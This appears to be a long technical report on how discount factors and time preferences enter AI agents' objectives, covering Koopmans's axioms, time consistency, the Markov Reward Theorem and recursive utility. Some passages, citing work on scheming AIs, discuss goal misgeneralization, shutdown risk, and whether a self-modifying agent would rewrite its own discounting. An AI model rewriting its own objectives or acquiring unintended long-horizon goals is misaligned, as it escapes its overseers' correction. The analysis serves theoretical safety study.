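# Time preferences in the objectives of AI agents: which are possible and which are desirable

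## What a time preference is and where an AI agent gets one

A time preference is how an agent weighs sooner outcomes against later ones. A person who takes $100 today over $110 next year has one, and so does a firm that turns down a quick profit to keep a customer for a decade. In 1937 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a simple model in which each further period of waiting shrinks the value of a good by the same proportion. Reinforcement learning, in which an AI program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, uses the same formula (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019, *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*). The formula is easy to state, but it is much less clear what it describes in a particular trained agent.

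### Steps, trajectories and rewards

The standard model divides time into steps. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. A delivery robot might see a street corner, turn left, and receive 1 if the turn completes a delivery and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in a run. The model usually assumes a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest state and action.

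Rewards arrive all along a trajectory, and the agent needs a single number by which to compare one trajectory with another. Additive discounted reward supplies it:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, usually a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives two reasons to use a γ below 1. The first is that it keeps the sum finite when the run never ends. With γ = 1, a reward of 1 per step forever and a reward of 2 per step forever both add up to infinity, so the sum cannot rank them. The second is that it gives the agent a reason to hurry. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

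Adding up rewards in this way is a choice. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the syntax of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing until someone fixes how rewards combine and which preferences the total represents. According to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019), Richard Bellman's classic 1957 study of this model came from an equipment replacement problem, and nobody had since established that a fixed discount suits goals in general.

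### The arithmetic of a discount factor

At γ = 0.99, each step of delay reduces a reward's remaining value by one per cent. A reward of 1 delayed by 100 steps is worth about 0.37 (0.99 to the power 100), so the agent would give up a reward of 1 now for any reward above 2.73 a hundred steps later. The half-life, the delay at which a reward counts for half, is ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69 steps.

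Engineers more often quote the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is 100 steps here. This is the sum of all the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, so a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth the same as an immediate reward of 100. About 37% of the total weight lies beyond the horizon, so the agent does not stop looking ahead there, as people sometimes assume.

| Discount factor | Half-life (steps) | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight after 100 steps | Weight after 1,000 steps |
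|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 | none | infinite | 1 | 1 |

An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the immediate reward. It is the extreme case of a myopic agent, one whose objective gives no weight to outcomes beyond a short horizon. A perfectly patient agent has γ = 1.

All these figures are in steps, and a step can be any length. With a γ of 0.99, a robot that acts ten times a second has a horizon of ten seconds, while an agent that acts once a day has a horizon of more than three months. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode* (2026) therefore sets the horizon in physical time, then calculates γ from the interval between actions.

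### Gambles over trajectories

An agent cannot simply pick a trajectory. It picks a policy, chance does the rest, and the result is a probability distribution over trajectories: a gamble. The usual theory for ranking gambles comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply its four axioms to an agent's histories, and explain them with fruit and chocolate:

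- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, then some weighting of the coin makes a flip between those two exactly as good as the banana for certain.

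An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions exactly when a utility function can assign each trajectory a number so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility (the average utility, weighted by probability). The function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

None of the four axioms refers to time, so the utility of a trajectory could be a discounted sum, or 1 if the trajectory ends with a finished bridge and 0 otherwise. Bowling and colleagues point out that one can always turn utility into rewards by giving the agent, at each step, a reward equal to the change in the utility of the history so far. But this reward generally depends on the entire history. Expressing utility as a discounted sum of Markov rewards requires a further axiom about delay.

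Time-separable utility is a sum of one term per period. For example, if a robot earns 1 unit of utility for each parcel, Tuesday's parcel adds the same amount to the total whatever happened on Monday, whether or not future utility is discounted.

Recursive utility combines the present outcome with the utility of everything after it, by a rule that need not be a sum. For example, if a run of days is only as good as its worst day, the utility from today onwards is the smaller of today's outcome and the utility from tomorrow onwards. Days worth 5, 1 and 5 then have a utility of 1. The discounted sum is also recursive, since it equals today's reward plus γ times the discounted sum from tomorrow onwards.

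Utility is non-separable when the value of one period's outcome depends on outcomes in other periods. The worst-day rule is an example, because improving Tuesday helps only if Tuesday is the worst day. Another is the goal of visiting as many different cities as possible, since a second day in Rome adds nothing. Unlike the worst-day rule, this goal does not fit the recursive pattern, because the total cannot be worked out from today's outcome and a single number for the continuation. A day in Rome and a day in Paris are worth the same on their own, but after a day in Rome, only the day in Paris adds anything.

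### Four places to look for a time preference

The γ in an agent's training code often belongs only to the learning method, though an engineer asked for the agent's discount factor would probably give that number. Many agents learn by policy gradients, where the algorithm runs the policy, compares the rewards that followed each action with what was expected, and makes the actions that did better more likely. A reward a thousand steps later also depends on all the actions in between, so it is a very noisy guide to whether the first action was good. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) takes the undiscounted total reward as its objective and introduces γ to reduce this noise. This adds some bias, because the method then mostly ignores effects far beyond 1/(1−γ) steps. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) adopts the same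 convention in almost the same words.

Training with a discount can help an agent even when its goal is undiscounted. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, trained simulated robots to maximize total undiscounted reward on tasks of at most 1,000 steps. They used PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, and varied the γ in the part that estimates future reward. Of the five values they tried, from 0.95 to 1, the best was always below 1. Less noise seems to explain only part of this, because a shorter horizon also made it easier for the networks to learn useful internal representations. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) reports a similar pattern on three reasoning tasks of up to 2,000 steps, where the goal was also undiscounted and agents did better when trained with a discount.

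It is also hard to infer any objective from the training code. Most of these algorithms use an update that applies the discount in only one half of the calculation. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) cites a proof by Nota and Thomas that this update is not the gradient of any objective function, discounted or not.

The length of a training episode also limits how far ahead an agent is trained to look. An episode is one run, after which the environment resets. An agent that maximises its undiscounted total reward over a ten-minute episode gives equal weight to the first and ninth minutes and none to the eleventh. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, warns that what engineers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation, need not match the period over which training actually pushes a model to look ahead. Carlsmith describes experiments by Krueger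 and colleagues in which an agent could each day take 1 point for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. Simple agents trained with policy gradients took the point. Some agents trained with Q-learning learned to give the 10 points, even though the method was supposed to ignore later days.

A trained agent's preferences are distinct from both γ and the episode. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts reward, which somebody specifies from outside, with utility, which an economist has to infer from people's choices. Anyone who studies a trained agent likewise has to infer its preferences from its choices. Engineers typically freeze the agent's parameters before they deploy it, and the deployed network turns observations into actions. If the agent learned by policy gradients, γ appears nowhere in that network.

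Suppose an agent was trained with γ = 0.99 and behaves optimally by that standard. Its behaviour fits a discount of one per cent per step, but it may fit many other time preferences equally well. In any finite environment of the standard kind, there is a threshold below 1 above which all discount factors have the same optimal policies, a result known as Blackwell optimality. If 0.99 is above that threshold, an agent with that discount factor and one with 0.999999 can act identically forever. Only a choice between less soon and more later can distinguish them, and the training environment may never have included one close enough for the two discount factors to favour different options.

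New situations do pose such choices, and in them the agent may pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Carlsmith imagines a model whose training rewards it for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. It could learn to want coins within ten minutes or coins over all time, and both goals might score equally well. Something like this has happened with spatial goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of a level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still run the level competently but headed for the wrong place.

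*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) goes further, arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and that an agent need not come to value reward at all. Turner limits the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn without an explicit model of the environment. One reply objects that gradient descent does search for policies that earn a lot of reward. This is a fair objection about behaviour in training, but it does not settle how the agent will handle a trade-off between sooner and later outcomes that training never contained.

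γ still matters. An agent discounts if it plans at run time with an explicit discounted sum. An agent that picks the action with the highest learned discounted value also discounts, to the extent that its estimates are accurate. Even under policy gradients, a low γ gives almost no credit to actions whose rewards come late, so the agent may never learn to take them. But failing to learn how to earn late rewards is different from caring less about them, and a γ of 0.99 in the training code doesn't by itself show that an agent cares less about late rewards.

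### Discounting because the future may not come

The fourth source of discounting is the risk that an agent won't survive to collect a reward. Even an agent with no special attitude to time should weight a reward by its chance of surviving to collect it. Fedus and colleagues, who build on work by the biologist Peter Sozou, show that a known and constant risk produces exactly the familiar formula. If the agent has a 1% chance of ending at each step, its chance of lasting t steps is 0.99 to the power t. Here γ is the probability of surviving one more step, so there is no discount if survival is certain.

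The formula changes when the agent does not know how large the risk is. Surviving each further step would be evidence that the risk is low, so the discount rate falls for more distant rewards. For one natural probability distribution over the risk, the weight on a reward t steps away is 1/(1 + kt), where k is the average risk. This is called hyperbolic discounting, and it fits human and animal choices better than a constant rate does. With k = 0.01, a reward 100 steps away keeps half its value and one 1,000 steps away keeps about 9%. If the risk were known to be 0.01, the same rewards would keep about 37% and almost nothing.

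Pure time preference means caring less about an outcome only because it is later, and not because it is less certain or less useful. Two agents can both use a discount factor of 0.99 per step, one out of pure time preference and the other because it faces a 1% risk of shutdown at each step. While that risk stays constant, they may make all the same choices. If their survival is guaranteed, the second agent no longer has a reason to discount, but the first discounts as before. The risk of shutdown is also a reason to discount only those rewards that the agent must be present to collect. An agent that wants a forest to be standing in a century has no reason to discount that outcome for its own possible shutdown, if the forest can survive without the agent.

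### Which evidence answers which question

These questions call for different kinds of evidence. Representation theorems establish which conditions a preference must meet before a given formula can express it, and they hold for any agent, whether or not it has been built. A single counterexample proves that a formula cannot express some goal, but it doesn't show how often anyone wants that goal. Formal models show what an ideal agent with a given time preference would do about power or shutdown, under assumptions that real systems may not meet. Finding out whether a training method instils the intended time preference requires training agents and testing them. Measurements of language models show which choices existing systems make, but usually not why. Deciding whether an agent should be patient, and on whose behalf, requires ethical argument.

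## What must be true of a goal for a discounted sum to represent it

The economist Tjalling Koopmans worked out which preferences a discounted sum can represent by starting from the preferences and deriving the formula. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) put a few simple conditions on how a planner ranks whole futures and worked out what followed. Each future is an endless stream of outcomes, one per period, which the planner knows in advance with certainty.

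### Koopmans's conditions

HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* sets out five postulates:

- Continuity: a slight change to a stream never causes a jump in its value.
- Sensitivity: the first period counts, so changing today's outcome alone can change the value of the whole stream.
- Independence between periods: if one outcome today is better than another given some future, it is better given any future. The ranking of futures likewise does not depend on today's outcome.
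- Stationarity: a preference between two futures stays the same when both are put off by one period behind the same first outcome.
- Boundedness: there is a best stream and a worst one.

Stationarity is the most disputed condition. It requires that a planner who prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31. The planner holds both preferences today, and stationarity does not restrict what the planner will prefer in 30 days.

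This form of independence separates today from everything afterwards, but still allows recursive utility that is not a sum. A sum also requires that trade-offs between today and tomorrow not depend on anything later. If a delivery robot would accept two fewer parcels tomorrow for one more today, it must be willing to make that trade whether the day after is busy or idle. *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) proves a simplified version of the theorem using this condition and stationarity. A discounted sum represents a ranking exactly when the ranking satisfies both, along with some technical conditions, mainly that the very distant future does not affect preferences much.

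### From the conditions to the sum

The proof has three main steps.

1. Trade-offs between periods 1 and 2 do not depend on later periods. Stationarity lets us put the same outcome in front of every stream without changing any ranking, so the same is true of periods 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, and so on. It also makes the ranking of what follows any period independent of what came before.
2. These pairs overlap. A 1968 theorem by William Gorman shows that, when overlapping groups of periods are each independent of the rest, the independence spreads to every group of periods. The ranking then has a utility of the form V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + V₃(x₃) + …, with a possibly different function for each period.
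3. Now put the same outcome in front of two streams. The functions V₂, V₃, V₄ … now value the entries that V₁, V₂, V₃ … valued before, yet by stationarity the ranking is unchanged. Two sums that rank all streams alike can differ only in their zero points and their common unit. So V₂ is V₁ multiplied by some constant, V₃ is V₂ multiplied by the same constant, and so on.

Write u for V₁ and γ for the constant, and the utility of the stream is

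u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + γ³u(x₄) + …

Independence produces the plus signs, and stationarity produces the constant γ.

### In what sense impatience is a conclusion

The argument so far does not require γ to be less than 1. That requirement comes from streams in which the same outcome repeats forever. Let R be the value of such a stream and u the value of one period. The stream consists of one period followed by the same stream again, so R = u + γR. If γ were 1, u would have to be zero for every outcome, so the first period could not matter, which contradicts sensitivity.

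If γ were above 1, R = u/(1−γ) would be negative whenever u is positive. Suppose γ is 2, a day with cake is worth 2 and a day with bread is worth 1. Cake forever is then worth −2 and bread forever −1, so the agent prefers bread forever. But it also prefers any finite run of cake followed by bread forever to bread from the start. Bleichrodt and colleagues exclude this with a condition on the distant future, which requires that if bread forever beats cake forever, it also beats a long enough run of cake followed by bread forever. This leaves only values of γ between 0 and 1.

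So the postulates imply impatience, although none of them mentions a preference for earlier outcomes. But Koopmans claimed impatience only "for certain broad classes of programs", and a γ of 0.999999 satisfies the conditions as well as 0.5 does. The result also depends on the infinite horizon, because an undiscounted sum is well defined if a run ends after 1,000 steps. According to a speaker recorded in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans found that over infinite time there is no utility function to maximise without a positive discount rate.

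A perfectly patient agent with an infinite future must therefore give up one of the conditions. An agent that ranks streams by their long-run average reward gives up sensitivity, because no single period can change an average over infinitely many periods. HET Website interprets sensitivity as an ethical rule against starving one generation for a permanent improvement afterwards. Someone who thinks every generation should count equally might still reject sensitivity.

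The discount must also shrink rewards faster than they can grow. If rewards can grow by 2% per step, a γ of 0.99 is too high, because 1.02 × 0.99 is slightly above 1 and the terms of the sum keep growing. Koopmans's conditions covered every possible stream of rewards, and Bleichrodt and colleagues show that this requires utility to be bounded. Their version avoids that requirement by ranking only streams whose discounted sum is finite.

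### Plans that survive the passage of time

Koopmans's planner ranks everything from a single moment, but time consistency concerns preferences at different moments. It requires that a plan preferred now still be preferred when the time comes to carry it out. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a person who has a fixed stock to consume over some period and can revise the plan at any time. Nothing unexpected happens and the person's tastes do not change, but the weight on each date depends on how far away it is. Strotz showed that the person will generally abandon the original plan unless the weight has the form kᵗ, where t is the delay and k is the constant discount factor. With such weights, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957.

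To see how a plan fails, suppose an agent weights immediate rewards by 1, rewards one step away by 0.1 and rewards two steps away by 0.09. It can have one unit of reward at step 1 or five units at step 2.

| When the agent judges | One unit at step 1 | Five units at step 2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 | Five units |
| Step 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | One unit |

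The agent plans to wait for the larger reward but then takes the smaller one, because the first step of delay removes 90% of a reward's value and the second removes only 10% of what is left. This cannot happen with a constant discount factor, because moving one step closer divides both values by the same γ. Economists call weights with one steep initial drop quasi-hyperbolic. The smoother hyperbolic curve, 1/(1 + kt), also produces reversals, and many people show a similar pattern with money. They prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later they take the $100 rather than wait one more day for the $110.

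Reversals can do much more harm than this. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that can cash in only once, for a reward that rises with each step it waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. The agent gives equal weight to the current step and the next one, and none to anything later. At every step it prefers to cash in at the next one, so it waits forever and gets nothing. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, an agent would cash in at the third step.

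Stationarity and time consistency are easy to confuse, because a constant discount factor satisfies both. In Strotz's example, someone wants champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday. They might prefer one bottle that day to two the day after, but not prefer one bottle on the 27th to two on the 28th. That violates stationarity if an outcome is just a number of bottles. But the person does not change their mind as the birthday approaches, so their preferences are time consistent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a similar example about wine on a particular day, and concludes that time consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none.

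A third condition, time invariance, links stationarity and time consistency. It holds when the agent compares delayed rewards in the same way whatever today's date is. Given time invariance, a time-consistent agent must also have stationary preferences. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, tested the three conditions separately in experiments where people chose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. At least half of the subjects were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the time-inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences, so present bias cannot explain why they changed their minds.

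### Would an agent rewrite its own discounting?

People who discuss AI safety sometimes argue that an AI that could modify itself would remove a hyperbolic discount but keep a constant one. At step 0, the earlier agent with weights 1, 0.1 and 0.09 can foresee that it will take the single unit at step 1. It now values that outcome at 0.1 and waiting at 0.45, so it would give up as much as 0.35 units now to change its future self. An agent with a constant discount factor foresees no such disagreement with its future self.

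The first part is sound if the agent foresees the reversal and can rewrite itself easily enough. Strotz had described the same motive in people, who use savings plans and insurance policies to bind their future selves. But it doesn't follow that the agent would adopt a constant discount factor.

Lattimore and Hutter let an agent have a different list of weights at every age, and prove that it is time consistent exactly when each later list equals the first list, restricted to the steps that remain and multiplied by some constant. The agent can therefore become consistent by keeping the weight it gave each step at step 0. At step 1 it still gives step 1 a weight of 0.1 and step 2 a weight of 0.09, so it waits for the five units. This works for any starting list. A constant discount factor is necessary only if the weights must also depend on delay alone. The list at step 1 is then the original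 list shifted one step later, and it can be a multiple of the original weights for those steps only if each weight is the same fraction of the one before.

A self-modifying agent has no obvious reason to accept that extra requirement. By its present preferences, no successor can do better than one with the frozen weights, because that successor ranks every later choice exactly as the agent ranks it now. Suppose an agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.01 and considers a choice between one unit at step 1,000 and two units at step 1,100. Its present weights on those steps are about 0.091 and 0.083, so it wants its successor to wait for the two units. A successor with the frozen weights would wait, but one with a constant γ of 0.99 would take the single unit, because at step 1,000 it would value the two units at only 0.73.

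Freezing can make an agent more patient than its designers expected. The hyperbolic agent loses about 1% of value for the first step of delay, but its frozen weights fall by only 0.09% per step around step 1,000. If the weights 1, 0.1 and 0.09 continue with each nine-tenths of the last, the frozen agent has a constant discount factor of 0.9 from step 1 onward. The steep drop from 1 to 0.1 then happens only once, so a designer who relied on it to keep the agent focused on the present would lose that protection.

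Constant discounting is stable only in a limited sense. An agent with a constant γ has no reason of this kind to rewrite itself, but the same is true of an agent that weighs all steps equally until a fixed retirement date. Lacking a reason to change also gives an agent little reason to resist change. If γ = 0.99 and rewards are at most 1 per step, everything after step 1,000 is worth at most 0.0043 now, so the agent would accept any rewrite that took effect only after that step in exchange for 0.005 units of reward today.

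For an agent that cannot bind itself, Strotz recommended consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those the agent will actually follow. In the example, an agent that plans this way knows it will take the single unit at step 1, so it values its position at 0.1. It would therefore accept 0.2 units at step 0 to give up both later options, while a naive agent would refuse because it expects to wait. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a rational policy of this kind exists for agents that know they are inconsistent. They also show that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in a constant discount factor, cause only small losses.

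Computer scientists have used time-consistent alternatives to a constant discount factor. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives its agents a fixed lifetime to keep their preferences consistent over time. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) applies several discount functions to a simulated agent and recommends a time-consistent one under which the agent looks further ahead as it ages.

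### The Markov Reward Theorem

Koopmans's theorem covers only streams whose outcomes are certain. For gambles, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. This axiom, temporal γ-indifference, restricts how adding a step to the start of a history can change utility.

The simplest case is γ = 1. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two histories the agent gets, one much better than the other. A step t, which is a single observation and action, can be added before either the good history or the bad one. Either way, the agent has an even chance of getting each history and an even chance of going through t. The two options differ only in which history t delays, and the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between them.

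An impatient agent would rather delay the bad history, so the general axiom adjusts the odds. Call the histories A and B. In one gamble, the agent gets t followed by A with probability 1/(1+γ), and otherwise gets B with no delay. The other gamble swaps A and B. The agent must be indifferent between the two. Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 4, t is worth 1 and γ is 0.5. Then t followed by A is worth 6, and t followed by B is worth 3. The first gamble has a two-thirds chance of 6 and a one-third chance of 4, and the second has a two-thirds chance of 3 and a one-third chance of 10, so both average 5⅓. In effect, the axiom requires the difference in value between A and B to be multiplied by γ when t comes first.

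The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a reward r(t) for each step and a discount factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t·h is the history that begins with t and continues with h, and the empty history has a utility of zero. To prove one direction, we apply the axiom with h as one history and the empty history as the other. Expected utility turns the indifference into u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), and calling u(t) the reward r(t) gives the formula. This reward is Markov because it depends only on the latest step.

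The discount factor γ may differ from step to step, so a reward at the third step is multiplied by γ(t₁)γ(t₂). The familiar discounted sum is the special case in which γ is the same for every step. Setting γ(t) = 0 can mark the end of an episode. Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that recovers the rewards and discount factors from preferences, partly by comparing a single step with the same step taken twice. If taking a step once is worth 10 and taking it twice in a row is worth 19, its discount factor is 0.9.

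Impatience follows from Koopmans's assumptions but not from those of Bowling and colleagues. They use finite histories, and count one policy as at least as good as another if its expected total reward is at least as high at every history length beyond some point. This allows γ = 1, in which case a policy with a higher average reward always ranks above one with a lower average. But if two policies' expected totals keep overtaking each other forever, the policies cannot be compared.

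The earlier *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) used a simpler condition called memorylessness, which means that the agent prefers gamble A to gamble B exactly when it prefers t followed by A to t followed by B. This is Koopmans's stationarity applied to gambles. Together with the first four axioms, it yields the same formula, except that γ(t) can be any positive number. The formula follows because two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in zero point and unit. Putting t in front of the gambles doesn't change their ranking, so it can only multiply their utilities by a constant, γ(t), and add a constant, r(t). The paper also gives a stronger condition, additivity, which forces γ to be 1.

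### Discount factors that vary and may exceed 1

Pitis reaches almost the same formula from preferences over prospects, his term for a starting state paired with a policy. Besides the four axioms for gambles, he assumes that the agent is indifferent between policies that lead to identical behaviour. The plan it prefers before taking an action must also be the one it prefers afterwards. Finally, the value of following a policy for n steps and then doing anything else must approach the value of following the whole policy as n grows. Together, these assumptions give a discount factor Γ(s,a) that depends on the state s and the action a.

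The motivating example is an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down but can't climb back up, and Pitis also assigns utilities to several routes that involve jumping. If each path is a single state, no fixed discount factor below 1 fits all these utilities. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the low path and the jumping routes would make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses the agent's preference between those two paths. A discount factor that varies with state and action can fit all the utilities.

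Γ can even exceed 1. Earlier theorists, including Meyer and Epstein, had ruled this out because utilities would grow without limit if a step with Γ above 1 could repeat forever. Pitis replies that the step may be impossible to repeat. The rules of chess do not allow the move e4 to be played forever, so a chess player need not have any preference about it. His axioms require only discounting in the long run. A step with Γ = 1.5 that is always followed by one with Γ = 0.5 multiplies later utility by 0.75 over the pair, so distant rewards still count for less.

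For an agent that acts optimally, the extra freedom makes no difference to behaviour. Pitis proves that for any fixed γ below 1, exactly one reward function gives the same best policy, with the same values, as the original preferences. But this fixed-γ version may rank other policies wrongly, as the cliff example shows, which matters because real agents seldom find the best policy.

### What the theorems can settle

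A theorem that states exactly when a discounted sum can represent a goal is useful for identifying the source of a disagreement. Anyone who thinks a discounted sum misrepresents some goal must reject at least one of the theorem's conditions, and which condition they reject determines which alternatives are available.

| Condition given up | Example of what becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Every single period counts | Ranking infinite streams by average reward |
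| Independence between periods | A discount factor that depends on the latest step |
| Stationarity | Hyperbolic weights, or a fixed retirement date |
| The distant future matters little | A constant γ above 1, with the cake-and-bread reversal |

The theorems cannot show that a rational agent must accept the conditions. One argument for time consistency is that others can exploit an agent without it. Suppose the agent with weights 1, 0.1 and 0.09 holds a ticket for one unit at step 1. At step 0 it pays a small fee to swap the ticket for one that pays five units at step 2. At step 1 it pays another fee to swap back, so it has its original ticket and has lost both fees. This is a good reason to avoid naive planning, but an agent that foresees the second swap can refuse the first. The argument also doesn't support a constant discount factor, because an agent with frozen weights would never swap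 back.

Opinions also differ on whether time inconsistency is a flaw. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* calls it "an artifact of bad planning". Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person at odds with their future self, as long as they take the conflict into account. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, go further and argue that a properly forward-looking person must be time inconsistent, because such a person cares about their overall well-being in future periods and not just the pleasure of each moment.

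Suppose, for example, that a person's well-being today is today's pleasure, plus 0.45 times tomorrow's well-being, plus 0.45² times the well-being of the day after, and so on. Today's well-being then counts the pleasure of the day after tomorrow twice, once through that day's well-being and once through tomorrow's. The weights on pleasure are 1, 0.45, 0.405, 0.3645 and so on. After a steep first drop, each weight is 0.9 times the one before, which is the quasi-hyperbolic pattern. Whether this person is making a mistake depends on whether it is reasonable to care about future well-being in this way, and a representation theorem has no bearing on that.

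Whether a preference violates stationarity also depends on how one describes outcomes. The champagne drinker violates it if an outcome is a number of bottles, but not if "champagne on my birthday" is a different outcome from champagne on another day. Pitis shows how to do this in general, by treating two histories as the same state only if they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences about what to do next, so that preferences depend only on the current state. But even a simple environment may need infinitely many such states, and an agent has to keep track of them to know what its reward is.

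## Recursive and history-dependent alternatives

If a planner keeps Koopmans's postulates but drops the further condition that makes utility a sum, the value of a stream takes the recursive form

V = W(c, V′)

Here c is today's outcome, V′ is the value of everything from tomorrow onwards, and W is a rule for combining them. Becker and Boyd (2002) survey such objectives in *Recursive Utility* and call W the aggregator.

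### What survives without the sum

| Objective | Value now |
|---|---|
| Discounted sum | u(c) + γV′ |
| Uzawa–Epstein utility | r(c) + γ(c)V′ |
| Worst day | the smaller of c and V′ |
| Long-run average | V′ |

Planning backwards still works as long as a better continuation makes the whole stream better. The agent finds the best action for the last step, then the best action for the step before it given what will follow, and so on back to the present. This is dynamic programming, which much of reinforcement learning approximates. The resulting plan is time consistent because the agent ranks continuations today the same way it will rank them tomorrow.

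The worst-day rule only just qualifies. If today is worth 1, the total is 1 whether every later day is worth 2 or 5, so the agent might plan for the 2s today and prefer the 5s tomorrow.

The long-run average is a degenerate case. Today's outcome drops out, leaving V = V′, and many other objectives satisfy the same equation, such as the lowest level to which a stream keeps returning. The equation alone therefore does not determine the agent's objective. The agent also never loses anything by putting off its work for one more day.

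### Discount factors that depend on consumption

In Uzawa–Epstein utility, named after the economists Hirofumi Uzawa and Larry Epstein, the discount factor depends on what the agent consumes. In one version that Becker and Boyd describe, the value now is γ(c)(V′ − 1), where V′ is the value from the next period on and γ(c) falls as consumption rises. Suppose γ is 0.95 on a lean day and 0.9 on a rich day. Lean days forever are worth −19 and rich days forever −9, so the agent prefers to be rich, but it is less patient when it is. A change in utility ten days away keeps 60% of its weight if the days between are lean, and only 35% if they are rich.

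Economists wanted this flexibility because a constant discount factor has odd consequences. At a fixed interest rate, a household with a constant discount factor tries to save or borrow without limit, unless the interest rate exactly matches its impatience. If households differ in patience, the most patient one eventually owns all the capital, and the others spend their wages on servicing debt. With Uzawa–Epstein utility, a household becomes less patient as it grows richer, so it can eventually stop wanting to save more.

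The formula in the Markov Reward Theorem, r(t) + γ(t)u(h), has this form. A reinforcement learning agent whose discount factor varies with its latest step can therefore have Uzawa–Epstein preferences and still maximise expected utility. A constant risk of shutdown also fits this form, since it multiplies every γ(c) by the probability of surviving the step.

### Separating risk from time

Uzawa–Epstein utility changes how an agent weighs the future. In 1978 David Kreps and Evan Porteus proposed preferences that instead change how it handles uncertainty about the future. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, writes them as

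V = u(c) + βφ⁻¹(E φ(V′))

The function u gives the utility of today's outcome and determines how willing the agent is to accept a bad day in exchange for a good one. β is the discount factor, which this report has so far written as γ. The function φ sets the agent's attitude to risk. To evaluate an uncertain future, the agent applies φ to each possible value of V′, takes the average (E), and then undoes φ. The result is the certainty equivalent, the sure value that the agent finds as good as the gamble.

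If φ is a straight line, the certainty equivalent is the ordinary average and the agent maximises an expected discounted sum. If φ is concave, like a square root, the certainty equivalent is below the average and the agent is risk-averse. When the future is certain, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel out, so two agents with the same u and β rank all sure streams the same way, even if their φ differs.

Suppose two delivery robots both count one parcel as one unit of utility and use β = 0.9. The neutral robot has φ(x) = x, and the cautious robot has φ(x) = √x. Each delivers 10 parcels today. Tomorrow, each can either take a reliable route and deliver 40 parcels, or take a mountain road that is blocked half the time and otherwise lets it deliver 100.

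| | Reliable route | Mountain road |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral robot | 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 | 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 |
| Cautious robot | 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 | 10 + 0.9 × 25 = 32.5 |

The cautious robot's certainty equivalent for the mountain road is 25, because the average of √0 and √100 is 5, and 5 squared is 25. The cautious robot takes the reliable route and the neutral robot takes the mountain road, yet both value a guaranteed x parcels today and y tomorrow at x + 0.9y.

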